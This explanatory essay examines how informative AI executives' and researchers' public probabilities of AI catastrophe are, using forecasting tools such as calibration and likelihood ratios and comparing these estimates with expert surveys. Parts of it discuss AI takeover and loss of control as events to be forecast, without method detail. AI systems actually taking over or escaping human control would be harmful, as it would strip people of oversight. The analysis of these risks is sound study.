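# How much information is in AI leaders' public estimates of the probability of catastrophe

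## What would make a stated probability of catastrophe informative?

On 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington, the journalist Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", the probability he puts on AI ending in catastrophe. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well". Other heads and co-founders of leading AI companies have given their own figures. Whether it makes sense to adopt, discount or ignore such a figure depends on how the speaker came to state it.

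The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. The commenter, a sceptical programmer named Tim Tyler, meant the probability of the world ending from any cause. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated it and suggested that they might want attention. The term remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI.

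Many people outside the industry first encountered these estimates in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. According to the same article, 10 per cent can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but outsiders may hear it as a risk that would stop almost anyone from boarding an aircraft.

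### Probability for an event that can happen only once

When a weather forecaster gives a 25 per cent chance of rain, the listener can picture many days with that forecast and rain on about a quarter of them. There is no such series of cases for AI catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that if probability is simply the observed proportion, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Richard von Mises, who defended a frequency theory, held that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning, and by that standard Amodei's 25 per cent has no meaning either.

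The subjective interpretation makes a stated probability meaningful by treating it as a degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti, an uncompromising advocate of this view, defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 25 per cent would buy or sell, for 25 pence, a ticket that pays a pound if it rains.

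Bets are a poor way to measure belief in the end of the world, because the winner could not collect. A man in Britain placed one during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Forecasting contests have a similar flaw. The LessWrong essay *how to define p doom and why it matters* points out that an unscrupulous contestant could simply forecast 0, because no leaderboard would be left after a catastrophe. The essay proposes an imaginary choice instead, in which a genie offers to settle the fate of the world with a wheel that comes up "lose" with probability p. If someone would spin when p is small and refuse when it is large, their p(doom) is the value at which they switch. Someone at 25 per cent would accept a 20 per cent wheel and refuse a 30 per cent one. This gives the number a meaning, but nobody can observe the choice, so the listener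 still has only the speaker's word.

Some people may also have no crossover point. Hinton, who has put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). A person who is guessing might hesitate over every wheel between 5 and 40 per cent. Subjective theories allow for this, because when a belief is imprecise, the price at which a person would buy a bet differs from the price at which they would sell it.

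Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* raises a harder objection, that every p(doom) reports how confident the speaker feels. It argues that there is no class of similar events from which to calculate a frequency, and that if one person gives 95 per cent and another 50, no observation could settle who is right. The essay concludes that a claim gives the listener no information about the world if it cannot be wrong about it.

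Most of the essay's premises are sound, but its conclusion goes too far. No outcome could refute a surgeon's visible worry, but a patient still learns something from it if that surgeon worries more before dangerous operations than before safe ones. Likewise, a person's belief carries information about the world to the extent that the world shaped it. The essay's argument from the spread of the answers, which run from 0 to more than 99 per cent, is stronger. If cardiologists with the same scans disagreed that widely, something besides the scans would have to explain their answers.

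### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Strict subjectivists in de Finetti's tradition ask only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another and change properly with new evidence, and a set of absurd beliefs can pass that test. Meteorologists have used long runs of forecasts to refine other tools for judging whether probabilities match what happens.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who says 25 per cent on forty occasions is calibrated if the event happens on about ten of them. Meteorologists call this reliability, and Zhu and Ebert describe it as how far a listener can take the probabilities at face value. Discrimination is the tendency to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists,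 treats calibration and discrimination as separate qualities.

An invented winter of 100 days shows how much they can differ. Snow falls on 25 of the days. The wind blows from the north on 50 days, and it snows on 20 of those and on 5 of the other 50. Each day, three forecasters state the chance of snow to a listener who cannot observe the wind. The almanac-reader knows the long-run average and says 25 per cent every day. The wind-watcher says 40 per cent in a north wind and 10 per cent otherwise. The alarmist watches the same wind but always doubles the true figure, saying 80 per cent in a north wind and 20 per cent otherwise.

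The Brier score grades all three. Hamill and Juras, in *Measuring forecast skill*, define it as the mean squared error of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 25 per cent forecast of snow scores 0.0625 if no snow falls and 0.5625 if it does.

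| Forecaster | Says in north wind | Says on other days | Average forecast, snowy days | Average forecast, dry days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac-reader | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Wind-watcher | 40% | 10% | 34% | 22% | 0.165 |
| Alarmist | 80% | 20% | 68% | 44% | 0.25 |

The almanac-reader is perfectly calibrated but tells the listener nothing beyond what a table of past winters would show. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes more generally that the long-run frequency is always a reliable forecast, though many people would agree that it is not very informative. The alarmist has the worst score of the three, no better than someone who says 50 per cent every day. But a listener who knows that the alarmist doubles the wind-watcher's numbers can recover them exactly by halving each forecast.

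The Brier score can be broken into parts that separate the two faults. It equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the weather is, which no forecaster can change. Resolution measures how far the forecasts sort days into groups with different frequencies of snow. In this winter each group's frequency is 15 points from the average of 25 per cent, so resolution is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, for both the wind-watcher and the alarmist. The almanac-reader doesn't sort the days into groups and gets zero. The alarmist's only fault is a calibration error of 0.085, the average of 0.4 squared for the north-wind days and 0.1 squared for the rest. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration afterwards but cannot improve resolution.

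A worse-informed forecaster can even be better calibrated. Suppose one of four events happens. A forecaster who gave each event a 25 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated. Another who gave 90 per cent to the event that happened and 10 per cent to each of the others is less well calibrated, although each of their estimates was closer to the truth. Some philosophers therefore think calibration is a poor measure of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*.

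Overstatement isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The JWGFVR guide gives the example of fog at airports, where missing an event is so serious that forecasters may be justified in predicting fog too often. A person who sincerely fears an AI catastrophe could reason in the same way. In the snow example, a listener can discover the doubling by comparing a winter's forecasts with the weather. AI catastrophe has no such record, and the nearest substitute is what the same people have predicted about things that have since happened or failed to happen.

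### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Odds make it easier to calculate how much a statement should change a listener's estimate. A probability of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3, meaning one chance that the event happens for every three that it doesn't, and 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. The listener multiplies their odds from before the statement by this ratio to get their new odds.

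The wind-watcher says "40 per cent" on 20 of the 25 snowy days (80 per cent) and 30 of the 75 dry days (40 per cent), so the likelihood ratio is 2. A listener who starts with odds of snow of 1 to 3 moves to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 per cent. The alarmist says "80 per cent" on the same days, so the ratio is again 2 and the listener should still end at 40 per cent. When the almanac-reader says "25 per cent", the ratio is 1 and the listener's odds stay the same.

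Simply adopting a speaker's number is therefore a special case. Philosophers call a speaker an expert for a given listener if learning that the speaker's probability is x would lead the listener to adopt x too. Most people treat the local weather forecaster this way. The wind-watcher's probability of snow deserves the same treatment, at least from a listener with no other evidence, but the alarmist's does not.

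The same method works for AI, though the numbers have to be made up. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI is very dangerous, with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, and an 80 per cent chance that it is fairly safe, with a 2 per cent chance. Their overall probability of catastrophe is then 7.6 per cent. Now a chief executive states a p(doom) of 25 per cent. If the executive would have said this with probability 60 per cent in the dangerous case and 30 per cent in the safe one, the statement is twice as likely in the dangerous case. The listener's odds on that case therefore rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and their overall probability of catastrophe rises to about 11 per cent, which is a real change but still far below the executive's 25.

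The same statement could be much more informative coming from someone else. Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If someone with his views announced 25 per cent, a listener might judge the statement ten times as probable in the dangerous case as in the safe one, which would raise their overall figure to 22 per cent. If a speaker would say 25 per cent whatever the evidence, from temperament or because it has become the stock answer, the ratio is 1 and the statement conveys nothing about the risk, even if 25 per cent happens to be correct. Saying that the risk is "above zero" is almost as uninformative, because almost anyone could say it in either case. Axios noted that Amodei had given 25 per cent before September 2025. A steady figure may mean that good and bad news have cancelled out, or that the speaker does not adjust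 it in response to news, and a listener cannot tell which from repetition alone.

### Between the evidence and the listener

Amodei's answer raises four problems that can keep a listener from learning what a leader knows: an unclearly defined event, the wording of the question, rounding, and the speaker's own interests.

Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity. In its own post about the exchange, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, VandeHei asks about the chance that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei answered about things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that leave most people alive. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several other events the term can mean, including death from AI within ten years, death within two centuries, and death shortly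 after someone builds superintelligence, if anyone ever does. A reader's comment below the essay imagines two people who both think that humanity will very probably lose control to AI without dying out. One gives a p(doom) of 90 per cent and the other gives 5, because only the first counts that outcome as doom.

Amodei's 25 and 75 per cent add up to 100, so he left no room for a middling outcome. If VandeHei had asked for the chance of extinction by a given year, and listed middling outcomes as alternatives, Amodei might well have given a different number. Because 25 per cent is a round figure, a person might also use it for any belief between about 20 and 30 per cent.

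The meteorologist Allan Murphy held that a good forecast must, among other things, match the forecaster's own best judgement. People speaking publicly may have interests that lead them to state a higher or lower probability than they believe. Critics called Hubinger's post a calculated dose of fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon described the opposite pressure, writing in the post quoted by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". Listeners should adjust the public figures upwards if Coxon is right and downwards if the critics are. Halving the alarmist's forecasts worked only because the listener knew both the direction and the size of the distortion.

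## What have AI leaders said, and about which event?

To correct a leader's figure for bias, one must know which event it refers to. The table lists public statements by heads, co-founders and board members of leading AI companies, and by one other senior executive, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. Most of the speakers did not give a deadline or a condition.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Figure or words | Event | Deadline | Condition |
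|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder, written interview | 5 to 50% | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Someone builds human-level AI |
| 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 to 25% | A "catastrophic outcome" (Axios's wording) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Feb 2024 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, podcast | Above zero | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Not stated |
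| June 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google, podcast | "Actually pretty high" | "P(doom) scenarios" | Not stated | Apparently before people rally to prevent it |
| July 2025 | Benjamin Mann, Anthropic co-founder, podcast | 0 to 10% | An existential or extremely bad outcome | Not stated | Not stated |
| By Sept 2025 | Elon Musk, xAI | As high as 20% | AI destroying the world (Axios's wording) | Not stated | Not stated |
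| 17 Sept 2025 | Amodei, on stage in Washington | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Oct 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI, video interview | "Big enough to take seriously" | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aug 2026 | Ibrahim, press interview | "Not zero" | Human extinction | Not stated | Not stated |
| 9 Sept 2026 | Paul Christiano, OpenAI board, own website | 4%; 15% | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | One year; three years | None |
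| Nov 2026 | Christiano, lecture | "High risk" | AI takeover | Three years | None |
| Nov 2026 | Christiano, lecture | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible |
| Nov 2026 | Christiano, lecture | "Maybe 20 percent" | Death, enslavement or collateral damage ends normal life | One year | Not stated |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Christiano, podcast | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | One year | None |

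Altman, Hassabis and Pichai gave no number. Pichai was speaking with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and the only figure that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported from their conversation, about 10 per cent, was Fridman's. Ibrahim said that anything beyond "not zero" would be "just me guessing" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...*). But in 2023 she, Altman and Amodei signed a statement that the world should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. Signing committed her to more than "not zero", because someone who put the chance at one in a billion could truthfully call it "not zero" but would have little reason to sign.

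In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI, but it doesn't update his estimate of 25 per cent. He warned at the outset that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood" (Amodei, 2026). UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* highlights the phrase "measurable probability", which could describe 1 per cent as well as 25.

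Two of Anthropic's co-founders gave estimates that don't overlap, though they presumably see much the same evidence. Mann said 0 to 10 per cent in July 2025, and Amodei said 25 per cent two months later. They may disagree about the danger, or Amodei may have been counting more outcomes as bad, but their statements don't show which.

Journalists have often specified the event when the leader did not. Axios described Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", but an earlier Axios column described it as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". After Amodei spoke of things going "really, really badly", Royle told Fortune's readers that "things" meant "our existence". Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* places many people's figures on a single scale, with a note that definitions, conditions and time horizons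 vary and that readers should compare the figures with caution.

### The September 2026 episode

In his resignation post of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic team leader who backed him within about a day, gave a figure of ">10% within the next decade".

The two deadlines sound alike, but Coxon's is the end of 2030 at the latest and Hubinger's is September 2036. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent by 2030 and 11 per cent by 2036 could agree with both men. Some of the coverage left out the deadline, as in the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'...*, kept the deadline, but Fox Business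 also gave the article a second title in which a senior official "admits" the risk, which makes Hubinger's estimate sound like a measurement the company was hiding.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that Hubinger's estimate was personal, not a company forecast. Other staff then described what their colleagues thought. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried. If Marks is right, some leaders who will say only that the risk is above zero may privately think it is much higher. But he gave no numbers, and he was generalising about a large group.

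The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) read the same posts very differently. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he took them as an announcement by Anthropic's staff that they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. He doesn't believe that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the posts reflect their writers' ideology and so are no reason to raise his own estimate of the risk of extinction. Others suspected that the posts were marketing. Coxon, who had left before his Anthropic shares vested, denied this in his post, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "the word doom is kind of silly".

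The size of the audience is also weak evidence about the risk. Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's post. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. The content of the warnings had changed much less than the public mood. By September 2026, over 70 per cent of Americans in some polls opposed a data centre being built near them, and Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

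Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described, in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Listeners who had already taken account of Hinton's and Amodei's figures learned something from Hubinger's post, because he was one more informed person willing to give a number. They should have learned almost nothing from the next hundred repetitions of it.

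### Deadlines and conditions

Hubinger's 10 per cent over ten years comes to roughly 1 per cent a year if the risk is the same every year. Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's post. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of losing control of AI at 4 per cent over the next year. That is about four times Hubinger's yearly risk, and at that rate the risk over ten years would be about 34 per cent. The two estimates are of different events, however, since people could lose control of AI and live. Christiano also put the risk over three years at 15 per cent, which is more than the 11.5 per cent that a constant 4 per cent a year would give, so he expects the yearly risk to rise.

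A statement can imply a probability without giving a number. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in November Christiano told an audience in Toronto that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die" was an AI accident. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. For AI accidents to overtake it, a listener's chance of dying in one must be above 20 per cent, assuming all other causes keep their present shares of the remaining deaths. Most people who repeated Christiano's statement probably didn't notice that it implied such a high probability.

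Conditions can change a figure as much as deadlines do. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reported that Christiano's "coin flip" applied only if AI development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hoped that the real risk was lower, because governments might step in. Pichai seems to have had a similar distinction in mind when he called the "underlying" risk high but said he was an optimist. He argued that people become more likely to come together to prevent a catastrophe as the risk rises.

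The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for stopping the development of superintelligence, has a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. The page distinguishes people whose p(doom) is high because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. The distinction matters to a government deciding whether to act, because an estimate of 50 per cent is a reason for action if it comes from someone who expects no government to act, but closer to a reason for despair if it comes from someone who thinks action would fail.

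Other speakers make their figures conditional on the technology arriving. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, said 50 per cent in October 2026, assuming that someone creates superintelligence. A listener who accepts his figure and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2035 should put the chance of doom from a superintelligence created by then at 20 per cent.

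Christiano has given enough numbers to attempt the same calculation in reverse. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised Christiano's view as a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in that year at about 10 per cent, and a takeover requires superintelligence, then he thinks a superintelligence built that soon would have a roughly 30 per cent chance of taking over. This estimate is rough because only the 1 in 3 figure assumes no slowdown.

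### Christiano's breakdown of his own p(doom)

Christiano had seen people misunderstand his numbers before. In an April 2023 essay, written when he ran a small research organisation, he answered several versions of the p(doom) question separately, and he added some conditional estimates in the comments.

| Event | Christiano's probability, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% |
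| AI takes over, including systems that other AI systems built | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die in that period because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| AI systems that humans built take over, if nobody makes any effort to prevent it | 50% |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46 per cent is the sum of 22 per cent for a takeover, 9 per cent for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15 per cent for humanity ruining its prospects while most people survive. About half of the takeovers he imagined left most people alive. By "most humans die" he meant that more than half of humanity would be killed, which is a weaker claim than extinction.

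So on a single day, Christiano could have answered "what is your p(doom)?" with anything from 11 to 50 per cent without changing his mind. Within a week of the essay, a headline in The Independent had reduced his estimates to a "50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Someone who takes that 50 per cent as the chance of extinction overstates his estimate by a factor of at least two and a half, and their own estimate could end up further from his than if they had never heard the number.

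Christiano added that his overall estimate might be 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. He asked readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit. He said that only the 15 per cent estimate had much to do with his job, and that he didn't recommend anyone defer even to that.

These warnings concern a man who has thought about the question for years and writes down his definitions. Leaders who answer in a sentence on stage are unlikely to be more precise. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson acknowledged the problem in October 2026, when he gave a range of 5 to 50 per cent "depending on the definition of doom".

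### Three beliefs that fit "25 per cent"

Amodei has not published a breakdown of his 25 per cent like Christiano's, and the phrase "really, really badly" can cover very different outcomes. Suppose three executives, Ana, Ben and Chloe, all use it and say 25 per cent. They divide the bad outcomes into human extinction, a lasting loss of control that leaves people alive, and lesser disasters, such as an engineered pandemic that kills tens of millions before the world recovers.

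| | Extinction | Lasting loss of control, with survivors | Lesser disasters | "Really, really badly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 4% | 20% | 25% |
| Ben | 8% | 12% | 5% | 25% |
| Chloe | 20% | 4% | 1% | 25% |

Ana and Chloe give the same answer on stage, but Chloe thinks extinction is 20 times as likely as Ana does (20 per cent against 1 per cent). In a world of about 8 billion people, that is an expected 1.6 billion deaths from extinction alone for Chloe and 80 million for Ana. If p(doom) covers only existential catastrophes (the first two columns), Ana's is 5 per cent, Ben's is 20 per cent and Chloe's is 24 per cent.

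They would also want different policies. Ana might spend most of a safety budget on vaccines, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and defences against cyberattacks. Chloe would consider most of that irrelevant and might want to halt the development of superintelligence. A minister who hears only "25 per cent" can't tell whether the speaker holds Ana's view or Chloe's.

Suppose the minister then hears that an AI system has helped someone make a dangerous virus. Ana might raise her total from 25 to 35 per cent, while Chloe, who worries about AI pursuing goals of its own, leaves hers at 25. Without knowing how each of them divided up her total, the minister might conclude that Ana is more alarmed about extinction than Chloe, when the reverse is true.

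Even a complete breakdown would leave the deadline unspecified. If Chloe's estimate is for extinction by 2100 and Ben's is for extinction by 2036, Ben may expect extinction sooner than Chloe does, even though his figure is less than half of hers.

### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton no longer works for an AI company, but his figure of 10 to 20 per cent is among the most widely quoted, and sources also disagree about which event it refers to. TechSpot quoted him giving it as the chance that "these things will take over". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the same range as the chance of human extinction within three decades. Lichtenberg reported it as the odds of an "AI-driven catastrophe".

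Unlike most of the leaders in the table, Hinton has also said how far other people's opinions moved his estimate. In June 2024 he told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that he personally thought the existential risk was more than 50 per cent. He said he didn't usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that he arrived at 10 to 20 per cent after taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew. The higher figure is his independent impression, based only on his own reasoning, and the lower one is his all-things-considered view.

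Hinton can honestly give either figure, and which is more useful depends on who else the listener consults. The 10 to 20 per cent is more useful to someone who consults only Hinton, because it already includes what his colleagues think. Someone collecting estimates from many experts needs the figure of more than 50 per cent, because the lower one would count the colleagues' views twice, once in their own answers and again in Hinton's.

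Suppose that three scientists reason separately and estimate the probability of catastrophe at 60, 10 and 5 per cent. They then compare notes, each gives the others' judgement as much weight as their own, and all three tell the press 25 per cent, the average. Any one of these announcements gives a reader as much information as all three. But the reader sees three experts agreeing on 25 per cent and is impressed, even though their separate estimates were far apart.

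AI leaders know one another, read the same essays and hear one another's figures in public, which may partly explain why they agree on numbers between 10 and 25 per cent. Christiano labelled his figures of September 2026 "all-things-considered". Amodei didn't say whether his 25 per cent was also all-things-considered, and Musk didn't say this about his own figures in the remarks that journalists usually quote.

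### Which figures have moved as AI advanced?

AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and late 2026, but most of the leaders' estimates barely changed. Amodei first gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent and later gave 25 per cent, which may be a small increase or just a shorter answer. Musk's estimate has stayed at about 10 to 20 per cent. Legg's dates from 2011 but still appears in lists of current estimates. An estimate of "above zero" can't change much, because it will remain true unless the danger disappears completely.

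Reports that someone has changed their estimate aren't always reliable either. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that Hinton had raised his estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity to between 10 and 20 per cent, but he had given METR the same range six months earlier.

Some people outside the companies have changed their estimates substantially. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, raised his from about 20 per cent to above 80 per cent in the two years to December 2023. The change shows that he revised his estimate in response to something, though not that the new estimate is right.

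A leader can have good reasons to keep the same estimate. Someone who expected rapid progress in 2023 and then saw it was not surprised, and only surprises should change a probability. This plausibly describes Amodei, since he and his co-founders were among the first to document how predictably AI systems improve with more computing power. Pichai's argument provides another reason, because if greater danger leads to greater efforts at prevention, the overall risk could stay the same.

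Still, someone who eventually learns the answer can't stay at 25 per cent for ever. If they update correctly, the squares of all their changes along the way will add up, on average, to 0.25 times 0.75, or 0.1875. A change of five percentage points contributes 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, so settling the question takes the equivalent of 75 such changes on average. Nearly all of this movement might come at the end, when it becomes obvious whether AI is under control. But if Amodei's belief really stayed at 25 per cent from 2023 to 2025, that implies he thought he had learned almost nothing in those years about how things would turn out. That would be surprising for the head of an AI laboratory, but it is possible. It is also possible that his belief changed in between and his public number didn't show it.

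His language has meanwhile become more urgent. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. That September he said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei: "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*. A danger can come closer without becoming more likely, just as the odds of a coin toss stay the same as the day of the toss approaches. If Amodei had given a deadline in both 2023 and 2025, a listener could tell whether he thought the danger was nearer, more likely or both.

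A deadline such as "within the next decade" moves each time a speaker repeats it. When Hubinger says it in 2026, he means by 2036, but if he said it again in 2031, he would mean by 2041. A speaker who repeats "10 per cent within the next decade" every year is therefore postponing the expected date each time. If the deadline stayed at 2036, each year without a catastrophe would be a reason to lower the figure, unless the speaker had learned something alarming in the meantime.

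Christiano is the clearest case of a leader whose stated figures changed. He became more worried between 2023 and September 2026, although his figure fell from 50 per cent to 15 per cent. The first figure was for any irreversible damage to humanity's future in the decade after powerful AI arrived, whenever that might be, while the second was for loss of control alone, within three years. In the 2026 statement he wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk in the very near term, because of the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment.

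Ten weeks later he seemed more worried. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, quoted him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance of a year in which AI kills or enslaves people or disrupts their lives through collateral damage. That event is much broader than permanent loss of control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he considered a takeover within a year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" and pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He added that the risk would be well above 10 per cent if developers raced ahead without precautions.

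Christiano's actual words are vaguer than a headline of "about 10%", which suggests that his estimate had more than doubled from September's 4 per cent. He had probably become more worried, given the evidence he cited, but his sentence would also have been true in September. In terms of ratios, 4 per cent is more like 10 than like 1, since 10 is two and a half times 4 and 4 is four times 1.

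## What do surveys and tournaments find, and how far does wording move the answers?

When AI leaders give a figure, they usually decide for themselves what counts as a catastrophe. Researchers who survey people about AI risk define the event and the deadline in advance and ask everyone the same question. Their results provide a comparison for the leaders' figures, but also show how much an answer can depend on the way the question is asked.

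The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, started in 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, 60 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the US public. In the ninth wave of questions, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population in the space of five years. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths.

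The institute asked for separate answers under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The last two rows of the table come from a tournament the institute held in 2022, where participants considered the same event without a scenario.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
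|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes rapid progress as increasing risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent after rapid progress, so they attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

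The institute's written summary gives only the experts' medians for this event, but it includes the superforecasters' median for a much smaller one, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The superforecasters put the chance at 70 per cent, the experts at 62 and the public at 35. So superforecasters may consider serious accidents likely and still doubt that one could kill a tenth of humanity, which would explain their low figures in 2022.

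The rapid row is the best comparison for the leaders' figures, because most of the leaders expect rapid progress. If Amodei's "really, really badly" means that a tenth of humanity dies, his 25 per cent is two and a half times the experts' 10 per cent. If he was counting every disaster that costs $100 billion or more, his figure is lower than the median expert's. He presumably meant something in between, so a listener can't tell from his answer whether he is more or less worried than the panel.

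Christiano's estimate is easier to compare with the experts'. In September 2026 he put the chance of losing control of AI within three years at 15 per cent. In 2023 he expected about half of AI takeovers to kill most people, and if he still does, his figure implies a 7 or 8 per cent chance that AI kills billions of people. The median expert put the chance of a smaller death toll by 2030 at 1 per cent, even assuming rapid progress. The panel answered in June, before the run of mathematical results that alarmed Christiano in the autumn, but he is clearly more worried than the typical expert was then.

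The panel's answers depend on a scenario, so combining them into one overall probability requires a probability for each scenario. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a rapid scenario, and 28 per cent to choose a slow one. If we treat these shares as probabilities and assume that the risk in a middling scenario is between those in the other two, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 is between 4 and 8 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because a forecast of how people will vote on a scenario isn't the probability of that scenario. The institute first reported the shares as probabilities and corrected the wording after readers objected.

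A study with a lower bar for catastrophe produced much more alarming numbers. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts considered 24 areas of AI risk and gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the Delphi method they used. The experts rated each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revised their ratings, over three rounds in late 2025.

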